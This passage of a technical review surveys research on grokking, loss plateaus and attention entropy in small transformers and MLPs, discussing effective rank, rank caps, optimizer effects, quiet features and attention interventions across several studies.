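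However, the second fall began well before its steepest point. It started about 1,900 steps before the onset, when test accuracy averaged 34% and had already passed 10% in 28 of the 29 runs. The start is the point at which the decline reached 20% of its peak rate, so it excludes any slower decline before that. By the onset, 37% of the second fall was complete. The rank of these weights thus fell while test accuracy was rising, and kept falling afterwards.

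After step 4,000, the effective rank fell by 60% in runs that grokked and by 15–23% in seven runs that memorized without generalizing. Six of those seven used weaker weight decay, so they are imperfect controls. At the weakest setting, two thirds of the random initial weights were still present at step 4,000, so part of the later decline was a delayed first fall. The closest control is the seventh run, a seed that failed to grok with the same settings as the runs that did. Its rank fell by 15%.

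Comparing runs at the same step avoids most of this difficulty. At step 15,000, the 21 runs that had passed their onset needed an average of 22 singular directions to account for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. The eight that reached it later needed 67, and the seed that never grokked needed 81. All 30 had the same weight decay and the same amount of training, so neither can explain the difference.

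### An MLP that generalizes at high rank

Mehendale and Chopra also trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 128 units. It reached 95% test accuracy at about step 12,600, when the effective rank of its first layer was 116 out of a possible 128, close to its peak. The rank did not fall 1% below its peak until about step 19,000, well after test accuracy had reached 100%, and it ended at 104. The rank fell after the onset of generalization in all 45 runs, which included multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113.

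The late fall came from the optimizer. Adam changes each weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, here $10^{-8}$. By step 20,000 the gradients had become so small that $\sqrt{v}$ was below $\epsilon$ for 87% of the weights. The update was then close to $-\eta m/\epsilon$, which is ordinary gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of $10^{-3}/10^{-8} = 100{,}000$. The strongest singular directions grew under these updates, and the largest singular value doubled, while the weaker half barely changed. Effective rank depends on shares, so it fell even though no direction had disappeared.

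To check this, they continued three runs from step 20,000, where the effective rank was 115.1, with other optimizer settings:

| Optimizer after step 20,000 | Effective learning rate | Effective rank at step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ | 1,000 | 117.8 |
| Gradient descent | 1,000 | 117.8 |
| Adam, $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$ | 10,000 | 114.8 |
| Adam, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ (original) | 100,000 | 104.8 |
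| Gradient descent with momentum | 100,000 | 103.8 |
| Adam, $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$ | up to 1,000,000 | 94.7 |

Test accuracy stayed at 100% in every run. A constant that few people adjust thus determined whether the rank rose or fell after generalization. Weight decay made the late fall smaller because it limited the directions that were growing. The rank fell by 14.9% from its peak without weight decay, but by only 0.5% with ten times the usual amount. Early in the transformer runs, however, weight decay lowered the rank.

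### Counting directions by predictions or by outputs

Researchers can count the directions a network relies on by deleting the weakest singular directions of a matrix until test accuracy drops. In the MLP, the number needed to keep 99% of the accuracy fell from about 110 around the onset to 65 at step 20,000, so the solution appears to have become more compact.

Most of that change came from an increase in the margin, the gap between the output for the right answer and the highest output for a wrong one. The median margin grew from 0.105 to 0.470 over the same period, so deletions could disturb the outputs much more before a wrong answer overtook the right one and changed the prediction. Mehendale and Chopra therefore also counted the directions needed to keep the outputs themselves within 10%. The count was 122 both before the onset and at step 20,000, and 127 at the end of training. Even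 an untrained network needed 116.

The loss function helps explain why the MLP needed so many directions. It was trained to output 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, a target that contains every frequency in equal strength. Leaving out a single frequency changes the outputs by $\sqrt{2/97}$, or about 14%, which exceeds the 10% limit. MLPs trained with cross-entropy, which does not require exact output values, eventually needed only 70 to 81 directions, but this drop came long after the onset.

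In the transformers, the narrowing did occur, and it came earlier. The outputs depended on 27 to 53 directions in each of the four main matrices 3,000 steps before the onset, and on 11 to 17 at the onset. For the MLP input weights, the number of directions had completed half of its fall 862 steps before the onset, almost 1,800 steps before the effective rank of the same matrix fell most steeply.

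Weight decay could explain this delay. Suppose that a matrix has 70 equal singular values and the network stops using 60 of them. If nothing else maintains those 60, weight decay shrinks them by a factor of $e$ every 1,000 steps. The effective rank is 64 after 1,000 steps, 44 after 2,000 and 26 after 3,000, and it falls fastest about 2,000 steps in. A trained network probably doesn't stop using directions all at once, but the example gives a delay of about the right length. If the explanation is correct, weaker weight decay should lengthen the delay. The existing runs can't test this, because none of the transformers with weaker decay grokked.

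### Capping the rank

To test whether low rank causes generalization, Mehendale and Chopra imposed it from the start. They wrote a weight matrix as a product

$$W = AB$$

in which $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, so the rank of $W$ cannot exceed $r$. Factorizing a matrix changes training even when $r$ is too large to limit anything. Gradient steps on $A$ and $B$ move their product differently from gradient steps on $W$, and weight decay on the two factors penalizes the sum of the singular values of $W$. A fair control for a capped matrix is therefore a factorized matrix with no effective cap.

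In the MLP, whether the rank cap appears to speed up or slow down grokking depends on the control. The ordinary network grokked at step 12,833 on average, and the network with a cap of 32 grokked at step 4,500, almost three times as fast. But the factorized network without a cap grokked at step 2,000, so the speed-up came from the factorization, and the cap more than doubled the time to grok. With caps of 16 or less, no network grokked within 100,000 steps.

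In the transformer, factorization slowed grokking, so a comparison with the ordinary network would exaggerate the harm done by the caps:

| Factorized matrix | $r$ | Runs that grokked | Mean onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| MLP input weights | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
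| Embedding | 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| | 16 | 0 of 5 | |
| | 8 | 0 of 5 | |

The finished solution needed only about 13 directions of the MLP input weights and 8 of the embedding, so most of these caps were high enough to allow it. No cap clearly made grokking happen earlier. Some of the averages are lower than the control's, but they exclude the runs that failed. Four of five runs grokked with the embedding capped at 24, and only one of five with a looser cap of 32, but with so few runs this difference can easily arise by chance. Some of the failed runs may have been slow to grok, because the embedding control took 18,050 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 5,900, and the main transformer runs lasted only 25,000.

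These results are good evidence that low-rank weights are not enough to cause generalization. They don't rule out every causal role for compression, because a cap imposed at initialization also restricts the network while it is still memorizing. Three thousand steps before the onset, the outputs of the uncapped transformers depended on about 28 directions of the MLP input weights. The cap of 32 allows that many directions and had no visible effect, while the caps of 24 and 16 allow fewer and seem to have delayed grokking. A penalty on the sum of the MLP weights' singular values has the same limitation, because it was applied from step 0. It lowered the effective rank to 78.5 before the onset and delayed grokking by 3,500 steps.

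Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, applied the pressure after memorization, and to hidden representations instead of weights. The added penalty was the representations' variance outside their few strongest directions. In MLPs trained on modular addition, the penalty moved grokking from about step 362,000 to about step 7,000, 52 times sooner. It worked best when it began between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Starting it at step 500 or 1,000 gave slower, less consistent results, so the timing of the penalty may matter as much as its strength.

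It is less clear whether lower dimensionality caused the speed-up. The penalty also falls if all the activations shrink, so it may act partly like extra weight decay, which can speed up grokking on its own. In Mehendale and Chopra's cross-entropy MLPs, increasing weight decay tenfold moved the onset from step 10,100 to step 2,300. Kazanskii's networks grokked fastest when the penalty spared 64 directions, and more slowly and variably when it spared eight or fewer. If low dimensionality were the cause, the stricter targets should have helped more. Penalizing the total variance of the representations, without sparing any directions, would be a useful comparison.

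### Why entropy seems to lead and rank seems to lag

Truong and colleagues found that the entropy of representations dropped 1,020 steps before generalization, while the rank of the weights fell fastest 905 steps after it. Much of this gap of almost 2,000 steps arises because the researchers dated the entropy change by its first fast drop and the rank change by its steepest point. The first fast drop in rank also came before generalization began.

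The studies also define the onset differently, as 99% test accuracy for the entropy and 95% for the weights. In the runs of Mehendale and Chopra, accuracy averaged 82% at 500 steps before the 95% mark and 97% at the mark itself, so the 99% mark probably came only a few hundred steps later. If accuracy rose as quickly in the entropy study, the events line up roughly like this:

| Event | Steps from 95% test accuracy |
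|---|---|
| Rank of MLP input weights begins its second fall | −1,900 |
| Memorized solution is half gone (excluded loss halfway up) | −1,000 |
| Outputs' dependence on MLP input directions is halfway down | −860 |
| Entropy of representations has dropped fast (separate runs) | about −1,000 to −600 |
| Rank of MLP input weights falls fastest | +900 |

The rule for entropy uses the previous 1,000 steps, so entropy was already falling before the date in the table. Both measures therefore changed while test accuracy was rising and kept falling after the onset.

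Some real delay between the two is still likely, because one spectrum describes the representations and the other describes the weights. If the earlier layers stop producing signals along some direction, that direction no longer adds variance to the representations, but its singular value in the weight matrix remains until weight decay removes it. The representations can therefore concentrate in fewer directions before the weights do. Measuring both spectra on the same checkpoints would test this, but neither study did.

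The two studies disagree more about cause. Truong and colleagues conclude that a fall in entropy is necessary for generalization in their setting, while Mehendale and Chopra call compression a signature of grokking, not its cause. Both conclusions could be true, since a network could need concentrated representations without needing low-rank weights. Mixing representations and capping weights both slowed grokking, but neither intervention settles the question, because both changed more about training than the number of dimensions.

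The rule for dating the collapse can matter far more than it does here. In the unpenalized runs of Kazanskii, the dimensionality of the deepest hidden layer fell below half its initial value between steps 15,000 and 25,000, more than 200,000 steps before grokking. The same study also describes a sharp collapse close to the transition. Dimensionality therefore leads generalization by most of the training run or by very little, depending on which event counts as the collapse.

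The timing of the fall also depends on architecture. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the embedding on tasks modulo 59, taking 90% accuracy as the onset of generalization. In a transformer without layer normalization, 87% of the total fall occurred before the onset. Adding layer normalization alone reduced this to 25%. These figures come from few seeds, and the reason for the difference is unknown. Truong suspected that the cause was normalization making the network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, but with a simpler normalization that has the same property, 90% of the fall still occurred before the onset.

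The figure of 87% agrees fairly well with Mehendale and Chopra, despite the late fall they report, once both studies use the same baseline. The 87% is counted from initialization, so it includes the fading of the random weights. Counted the same way, 78% of the fall in Mehendale and Chopra's embedding also came before the onset, and their transformer had no layer normalization either.

Rank measured at the onset is also a poor guide to the final solution. In MLPs whose overall weight size Truong held fixed, the embedding's effective rank at the onset was typically about three times its final value, and it took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to complete most of the fall. Rank can also fall again after a long plateau. In some MLPs with weak weight decay, it settled at about 22 after grokking and much later dropped to about 4 as the overall size of the weights doubled.

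### Description length and early warnings

Other measures of complexity show a similar order. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) estimated how short a description of a network can be. They rounded its weights and removed weak singular directions as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with a standard file compressor. In transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the compressed size rose during memorization and fell as the networks generalized. The effective rank of the weights also fell. Networks without regularization stayed complex and never generalized.

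The shape of the curve depends on how the weights are simplified before compression. Compressing the raw weights gave a nearly flat curve, because random detail takes up most of the file. Rounding the weights without removing directions did not show the rise and fall in the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay. The main curves also average six seeds, so they are unsuitable for separating events a thousand steps apart.

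DeMoss and colleagues then penalized the spectral entropy of the weights during training and report that their method causes grokking. But they combined this penalty with weight noise and weight decay, and networks trained with weight decay alone also grokked. The experiment therefore doesn't show that lower spectral entropy caused the grokking.

*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also finds that complexity falls as the network generalizes, and presents its explanation of the mechanism as a hypothesis. According to Mehendale and Chopra, Lei and Xu (2026) used the network's Jacobian, which measures how its outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, and concluded that grokking consists of construction followed by compression. This fits the transformer results, in which the generalizing algorithm was already forming when the rank of the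 weights began to fall for the second time.

If construction comes first, a measure of it might give earlier warning than rank. Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of synchronization between Fourier components reached its later level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested a related signal, their score for how close the weights are to a single wave. It rose even in the transformers that never grokked. For each unit, the score is the sum of the fourth powers of the normalized Fourier amplitudes, which is 1/2 for a single wave and about 0.02 to 0.03 for random weights. They set an alarm for when the score's average over units rose three standard deviations above its mean in an initial baseline period.

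The alarm also went off in all five MLPs trained on random labels, where there is no rule to learn. In the MLPs that did grok, it usually went off as soon as the baseline period ended, so lengthening the baseline from 2,500 to 10,000 steps cut the typical warning time from 10,000 steps to 2,500. They tried 63 combinations of measure, baseline and threshold on the MLPs. Only one, based on the size of the gradient, gave early warning in every grokking run without a false alarm, and they treat that result as exploratory because they tried so many combinations.

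## Matrix completion and window sums: what changes during a loss plateau

Unlike the modular addition networks, a network that gets new examples at every step has nothing to memorize, but its loss can still plateau. Researchers have examined networks during such plateaus on small tasks, including filling in missing matrix entries and summing neighboring numbers in a list.

### Filling in a matrix

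In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row starts with 0.2 and 0.4 and the second starts with 0.3, the second row's next number must be 0.6. In a matrix of rank 2, every row is a weighted sum of two fixed rows, and a missing number can still be calculated from the others if enough of them are visible.

Gopalani and colleagues trained a small BERT model on this task. BERT is a transformer without a causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. They made each 7 × 7 matrix by multiplying a 7 × 2 matrix by a 2 × 7 matrix, with the entries of both drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and then replaced 30% of the entries in the result with a mask token. The network had four layers with eight attention heads each, and it output all 49 entries. They trained it on mean squared error, using 256 new matrices at every step. The loss dropped sharply near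 step 15,000 and ended at about 0.004.

Before the drop, the network seems to have copied the visible entries and answered 0 for the missing ones. Each entry is a sum of two products with a variance of 1/9 each, so always answering 0 would give an average squared error of 2/9, or about 0.222. At step 4,000, the measured error was 0.2236 on missing entries and 0.0003 on visible ones.

To test this, Gopalani and colleagues replaced the mask tokens with the token for an ordinary number such as 0.44. The early network output 0.44 at those positions, with a typical error of 0.02. It did the same on matrices of random numbers, which have no low-rank structure to exploit. The finished network would probably return 0.44 too, because it still copies visible entries. The test therefore shows that the early network copies, but it doesn't distinguish the early network from the finished one.

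Ablating attention does separate them. Gopalani and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all tokens and measured the error again:

| Network | Missing entries, normal attention | Missing entries, uniform attention | Visible entries, normal attention | Visible entries, uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4,000 | 0.2236 | 0.2236 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Step 50,000 | 0.0128 | 0.2183 | 0.0001 | 0.0037 |

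Before the drop, attention made no difference to the missing entries. Afterwards the network depended on it almost completely.

Uniform attention might also hurt performance just by giving later layers activations unlike any in training. Another test by Gopalani and colleagues avoids this problem. They gave the trained network a matrix with all its signs flipped, but inserted the attention outputs it had produced for the original matrix. Its predictions for the missing entries matched the original matrix with an error of 0.014, about the same as its normal error. The attention outputs therefore carry the information that determines these predictions.

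They also swapped weights between the two networks. Moving the finished query, key and value weights into the early network left its error on missing entries at 0.2246. They take this as more evidence that attention has little effect at that stage. It also shows that finished attention weights don't help until the rest of the network can use them. With the early attention weights, the finished network still copied visible entries with an error below 0.001.

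Positional embeddings, like attention, matter for predicting the missing entries. When Gopalani and colleagues shuffled the positional embeddings in the finished network, it still copied the visible entries well, but its error on missing entries rose to 0.57, more than twice the error of always answering 0.

This is strong evidence that the algorithm changes from copying alone to computing the missing entries from the visible ones, but nobody has fully worked out the second algorithm. Some heads attend to the row of the entry in question and others to its column. Forcing uniform attention on nine heads that mostly ignore missing entries raised the error from 0.014 to 0.19. The network does not use nuclear norm minimization, a standard method that looks for the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values. Its error on missing entries was about a third that of a close variant of that method,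 and its answers had a larger sum of singular values.

### The same drop can mark a different change

Gopalani and colleagues also trained a GPT-style network, which has a causal mask and writes out the completed matrix one token at a time. Its loss dropped suddenly too, but it learned to copy the visible entries at the drop, whereas BERT learned to copy them before its drop. The GPT-style network never matched BERT on the missing entries.

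The difference makes sense if learning where to attend is the slow part. BERT can copy without attention because each output is at the same position as its input, but the GPT-style network has to fetch each entry from earlier in the sequence with attention. In both cases, the loss dropped when attention became useful.

To find out which parts of BERT were slow to learn, Gopalani and colleagues reset one component at a time to random weights and retrained it with the rest of the trained network frozen. The MLPs and the token embeddings, which represent the numbers, learned without a plateau. The attention layers and the positional embeddings each went through a plateau and a sudden drop in loss. The positional embeddings needed almost 40,000 steps, compared with about 15,000 for the whole network in normal training. This may be because the frozen components can't adapt to the one being trained.

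### Adding up neighbors

Gopalani and Hu studied a task for which they knew exactly where the network should attend. In the moving-window-sum task, the network reads 16 numbers $x_1, \dots, x_{16}$ between 1 and 16 and then outputs

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = (x_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 17 \quad \text{for } i \geq 2$$

If the list starts with 5, 14 and 9, the output starts with 5, 2 and 6. The network had one layer and one attention head. Its attention did not use softmax, because earlier work had attributed long plateaus to it, so the attention weights could be negative and did not have to sum to one. With softmax, the plateau was longer but otherwise similar.

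Their attention progress measure is the share of attention, ignoring signs, that goes to the right places:

$$\mathrm{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in \Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention from output position $i$ to token $j$, and $\Omega$ contains the pairs the task requires, with one input for $y_1$ and two for each later output. Attention spread evenly over all the tokens each output can see would score about 0.08. A head that always attended to one wrong token would score 0, although its attention would be as concentrated as possible.

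They also measured the cosine similarity between the representations $h_i$ and $h_j$ at different output positions, just before the final matrix that produces the logits:

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

Within about 50 steps, the network began to output the same number many times in a row. About 80% of its outputs equaled the next one, compared with about 6% in correct answers. The average cosine similarity rose to about 0.95, excluding the first position, which the network already got right. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. The collapse appeared after the attention layer but not in the embeddings that enter it.

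Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but attention progress rose noticeably, and both repetition and similarity declined. The loss dropped sharply later. Over the whole run, attention progress climbed from near 0 to near 0.8, much more gradually than the loss fell.

Effective rank would detect this collapse only if computed without centering. Suppose that 15 representations have the same length and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.95. Without centering, the shared direction accounts for about 95% of the total squared length, and the effective rank computed from squared singular values is about 1.4. Centering removes the shared direction and leaves 14 equal ones, so the effective rank is 14. It would still be 14 if the similarity fell to 0.5 or 0. A researcher who tracked only the centered version could miss both the collapse and the recovery.

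### Pushing attention toward the right pattern

Gopalani and Hu tested the role of attention by multiplying the attention weights at the required pairs, except those for the first output, by a constant during training. With a factor of 10 from the first step, the loss fell much sooner, and the similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. When they applied the factor from step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity dropped immediately. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 prolonged the plateau, and the outputs stayed repetitive throughout.

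They also trained networks in which one part was finished from the start and frozen:

| Finished part | Result |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, query and key weights | No clear plateau; similarity peaks at about 0.45 |
| Embeddings and all attention weights | No clear plateau, slightly faster; similarity peaks at about 0.15 |
| MLP | Plateau and collapse remain |
| Embeddings and final matrix | Plateau and collapse remain |

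The runs with finished attention also had finished embeddings, but embeddings alone did not help, so attention must have made the difference. This also fits the failed weight swap in matrix completion, which combined finished attention weights with unfinished embeddings. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that a similar intervention removed the plateau on sparse linear maps.

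These interventions show that attention delays the drop in the loss. They don't show that the similarity of representations does, because they changed both together. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that similarity causes the delay. In one of its artificial tasks, networks trained in the ordinary way didn't fully collapse, but they stayed on the plateau about as long as networks that did collapse under another training method.

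Collapse can also be harmless. Gopalani and Hu trained a network to repeat the first input 16 times. The average similarity reached about 0.5 after a single step, but the loss had no plateau because this task requires nearly identical representations.

### Why attention is slow to learn

Gopalani and Hu left open why attention takes so long. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, offer an answer for a very simple transformer that must decide whether a string contains a certain symbol. Its output is

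$$f = \sum_i \beta_i \gamma_i - 1$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the total attention on symbol $i$ and $\beta_i$ is that symbol's output weight. If $\alpha_k$ is the attention score of symbol $k$, raising it changes the output at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_k} = \gamma_k\left(\beta_k - \sum_i \beta_i \gamma_i\right)$$

The attention shares sum to one, so the bracket is zero whenever all the output weights are equal. Moving attention from one symbol to another then has no effect, so the gradient carries no information about where to attend until the output weights differ.

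Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that a model can learn the task with one step on the output weights, then one large step on attention, then further training of the output weights. If the attention step comes first, starting from uniform attention, training fails for at least one choice of symbol. They suggest that this may help explain the abrupt learning that Gopalani and Hu observed.

It is probably not the whole explanation. When Gopalani and colleagues retrained only BERT's attention layers, the components that process their output were already trained, yet the loss still plateaued, though more briefly than in normal training.

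### Collapse in larger models

Gopalani and Hu found similar collapse early in the training of language models. They gave 100 school science questions to Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and let them generate eight tokens for each question. The average similarity of the last-layer representations was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, another openly released language model, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600.

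The resemblance to the small networks is clear, but the evidence about its cause is much weaker. A model that generates eight line breaks also receives them as input, which by itself makes the representations more alike. Gopalani and Hu did not intervene on attention in these models or identify the pattern the attention heads were learning.

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) tracked effective rank in transformers of six sizes that each learned eight algorithmic tasks at once. The effective rank fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. Accuracy on the hard tasks passed 50% only after that, so Billa treats the fall as a precursor of learning.

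The order is not very informative, because the fall came at about the same time for every task. The hard tasks at medium difficulty took between 2,600 and 6,900 steps to learn, so almost anything that happened in the first 1,000 steps would have come before the networks learned them. The fall gave no advance warning for easy tasks, which the networks learned while it was happening. This argument does not cover later changes in effective rank during pretraining.

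### Quiet features

A network can also compute parts of an answer before doing so noticeably lowers its loss. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in transformers trained on ten tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, graph search and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. They trained 18,544 networks with different sizes, settings and amounts of computation. On six tasks, the best loss for a given amount of computation stayed flat or fell slowly, then dropped quickly. They found similar drops within single training runs.

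For each task, Naidu and colleagues chose intermediate values that a standard algorithm computes, such as the carry bits in addition. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict such a value from a network's representations, on 10,000 examples that the network had not seen. Before the loss fell, probes could predict the carry bits for early positions. They could also predict the queue of points still to visit in a graph search, starting with the late positions. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features. Loud features, such as the running maximum in the list task, appeared only when the loss fell or later.

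To test whether the networks use these features, the researchers removed the direction that a probe used, so that the probe could no longer distinguish a carry from no carry. Compared with removing a random direction, this lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points in 16-bit addition, 50 in 32-bit and 75 in 64-bit. Removing the queue lowered accuracy by 44 points. The results for another feature, a bit of the first number, were erratic. Accuracy did not fall at 16 bits, but it fell by 93 points at 32 bits and 6 points at 64 bits.

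This is good evidence that finished networks use the carry, but weaker evidence about the plateau, because the addition networks had already solved the task when Naidu and colleagues removed the feature. The 2025 version of *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* reports that their test loss was less than a billionth before the removal. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the loss dropped, which may mean that the networks replaced them with other representations. Removing an early feature and then continuing training would show whether the later drop depends on it.

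### How smooth progress produces a sudden drop

Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because these tasks are all-or-nothing. Binary addition illustrates this. Each bit of the sum depends on three bits, the two input bits and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Someone who knows only two of the three can guess the sum bit no better than chance.

Suppose that a network gets each of the three bits right with probability $p$, that the errors are independent, and that it combines the bits correctly. Its answer is then right with probability

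$$\frac{1 + (2p-1)^3}{2}$$

If its stated confidence matches that probability, the cross-entropy loss is as follows:

| Each ingredient right | Answer right | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 75% | 56% | 0.685 |
| 90% | 76% | 0.556 |
| 99% | 97% | 0.133 |

When $p$ is halfway between chance and certainty, the loss has fallen by only about 1%. If $p$ rose steadily during training, the loss would seem stuck and then drop, even though none of the underlying components had changed suddenly.

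The loss can also hide progress when a network's output is still too small. *Awakening of the Buddha* (Kumar, 2026) trained two-layer networks, starting from very small weights, on a function of two directions in their input. By step 200, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the network had found those directions had risen from 0.028 to 0.986, while the loss was still close to its starting value of one. The weights had turned in the right directions before they had grown enough to affect the output much. Kumar also fitted a new output layer to the network's features at both points. The error was 0.83 with the features from the start of training and 0.46 with those from step 200, so the features were already useful by then.

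In modular addition, training loss can be uninformative for another reason. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) points out that once every training answer is correct, the loss measures only confidence, so it can stay fairly flat while the features change.

The step assigned to a transition depends on which quantity a researcher tracks. In the matrix completion run, the token embeddings reached their final arrangement before step 15,000, the loss dropped at about step 15,000, and the positional embeddings began to group by column only at about step 20,000. Copying improved throughout the plateau. Between steps 1,000 and 14,000, the error on visible entries fell by a factor of 27, but this lowered the total loss by only about 1%.

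## Sparse attention patterns: drops in attention entropy as parts of a task are learned

The attention progress measure that Gopalani and Hu used on window sums requires knowing which tokens matter. Attention entropy doesn't, so it might show that a network has found the right tokens even when researchers can't identify them. The clearest case for it comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues at New York University, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They first studied how abilities appear in the Pythia language models, then tracked the entropy of each head in a small transformer on an artificial task. The artificial task shows more clearly what a drop in entropy can mean, because its correct attention pattern is known.

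### Learning a matrix row by row

In the sparse linear map task, the network reads 16 random bits and then predicts 16 output bits. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits: 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the fifth output depends on inputs 2, 7 and 11, and these are 1, 0 and 1. Two of them are 1, so the output is 0. Changing input 7 to 1 would make the output 1, while changing any of the other 13 inputs would do nothing. For all the outputs together,

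$$y = Ax \bmod 2$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs, $y$ is the list of outputs, and each row of the matrix $A$ has a 1 at the three positions that matter for one output. $A$ stays the same for a whole training run, so the fifth output depends on the same three positions in every example. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16, and a network that finds only two of the right ones still can't beat chance.

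The transformer had one layer with eight attention heads. Its total loss went through long plateaus separated by sharp drops. Baherwani and colleagues split the loss by output bit and found that each drop came from the network learning one row of $A$. The loss on the corresponding bit fell from about 0.693, the loss from guessing, to almost zero, which lowered the total loss, an average over the 16 output bits, by only 0.043. Networks with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

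In one jump that the researchers examined in detail, the network learned one row between steps 2,500 and 3,000, and the entropy of two of the eight heads dropped. Before the drop, both heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Afterwards, they jointly attended to the positions that mattered for that row. According to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post about the study, the researchers picked out these two heads by their drop in entropy. They then compared the heads' attention with $A$ to find out what the heads had learned.

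This is good evidence for one jump in one run. Counting how many of the 16 rows came with a drop in entropy, and how many drops came without a newly learned row, would show how reliable the signal is.

### Entropy after averaging over a batch

The formula for each head's entropy was

$$-\sum_{i=16}^{31} \sum_{j=0}^{15} s_{ij} \log s_{ij}$$

where $i$ runs over the output positions, $j$ runs over the input positions, and $s_{ij}$ is the attention from $i$ to $j$, averaged over a batch of examples. Because the averaging comes first, a head scores low only if it attends to few positions and these are the same in every example. That suits the linear map task, in which the right positions never change.

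The same formula could miss learning entirely on a task where the right position depends on the content, because a head that always finds the right token can have the same averaged attention as one that has learned nothing. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial tasks involve only positional patterns and that patterns such as induction heads may behave differently.

A second score can separate these cases. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, defined attention variability, which measures how far a head's attention on each input departs from its average attention, on a scale from 0 to 1. For heads that can see 16 tokens, the scores are as follows:

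| What the head attends to | Average of the entropies | Entropy of the average | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 tokens evenly | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0 |
| One token, always at the same position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One token, equally likely to be anywhere | 0 | 2.77 | 0.94 |

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the entropy and variability of attention in a transformer trained on linear regression. Both measures fell in the heads that settled into fixed patterns, although attention can sharpen without becoming more fixed.

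The formula also leaves out attention to earlier output bits, so the score can fall even when attention to the inputs stays evenly spread. If a head attended evenly to the 16 inputs and then moved half of its attention to earlier outputs, its score for that position would fall from 2.77 to 1.73. The researchers also looked at the attention maps, which guards against mistaking such a drop for more concentrated attention to the inputs.

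### Adding the true pattern to the attention scores

To test whether attention was holding the network back, Baherwani and colleagues added a constant multiple of the true pattern, $cA$, to the attention scores of every head before the softmax. Gopalani and Hu's earlier experiment was similar, but multiplied the attention weights. Adding $c$ to a score multiplies that token's weight by $e^c$ relative to the others. For example, if a head attends evenly to the 16 inputs, the three correct ones receive 19% of its attention, and with $c = 3$ they would receive 82%.

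With the added pattern, the network learned the linear map smoothly and almost immediately. The effect was largest on a harder version in which each output depended on eight inputs. The ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the network with the added pattern converged in under 1,000.

They found the same on a cellular automaton task, in which each cell's next color depends on itself and its two neighbors. The network must also work out from earlier states which of many rules applies. Larger states led to longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Adding the right pattern shortened the plateau to about 100 steps, regardless of state size.

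These results show that finding the right positions is the slow part of both tasks, but not that low entropy itself helps. Adding a pattern with the same number of positions in each row, but the wrong ones, would lower entropy just as much and would presumably make learning harder.

Some attention patterns don't require a drop in entropy. If each output is the parity of all 16 inputs, a head can attend to them evenly, as it roughly does before training. The researchers found that networks learned such dense patterns easily when the state had 8 or 16 bits. The hardest patterns to learn used about half of the inputs, where the number of possible subsets is largest. Perfectly even attention to eight of 16 inputs lowers the entropy by only 0.69, compared with 1.67 for three inputs. The size of a drop is therefore a poor measure of how difficult the pattern was to learn.

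Attention entropy may also drop fairly late in learning. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studied a simplified attention model that must learn to use one token and ignore the rest. As in Han and Ghoshdastidar's model, attention received no useful gradient until the weights that process the attended token had begun to learn. Attention and these weights then sped up each other's learning. A researcher who tracked only attention entropy in this simplified model would miss the start of the process.

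### When abilities appear in Pythia models

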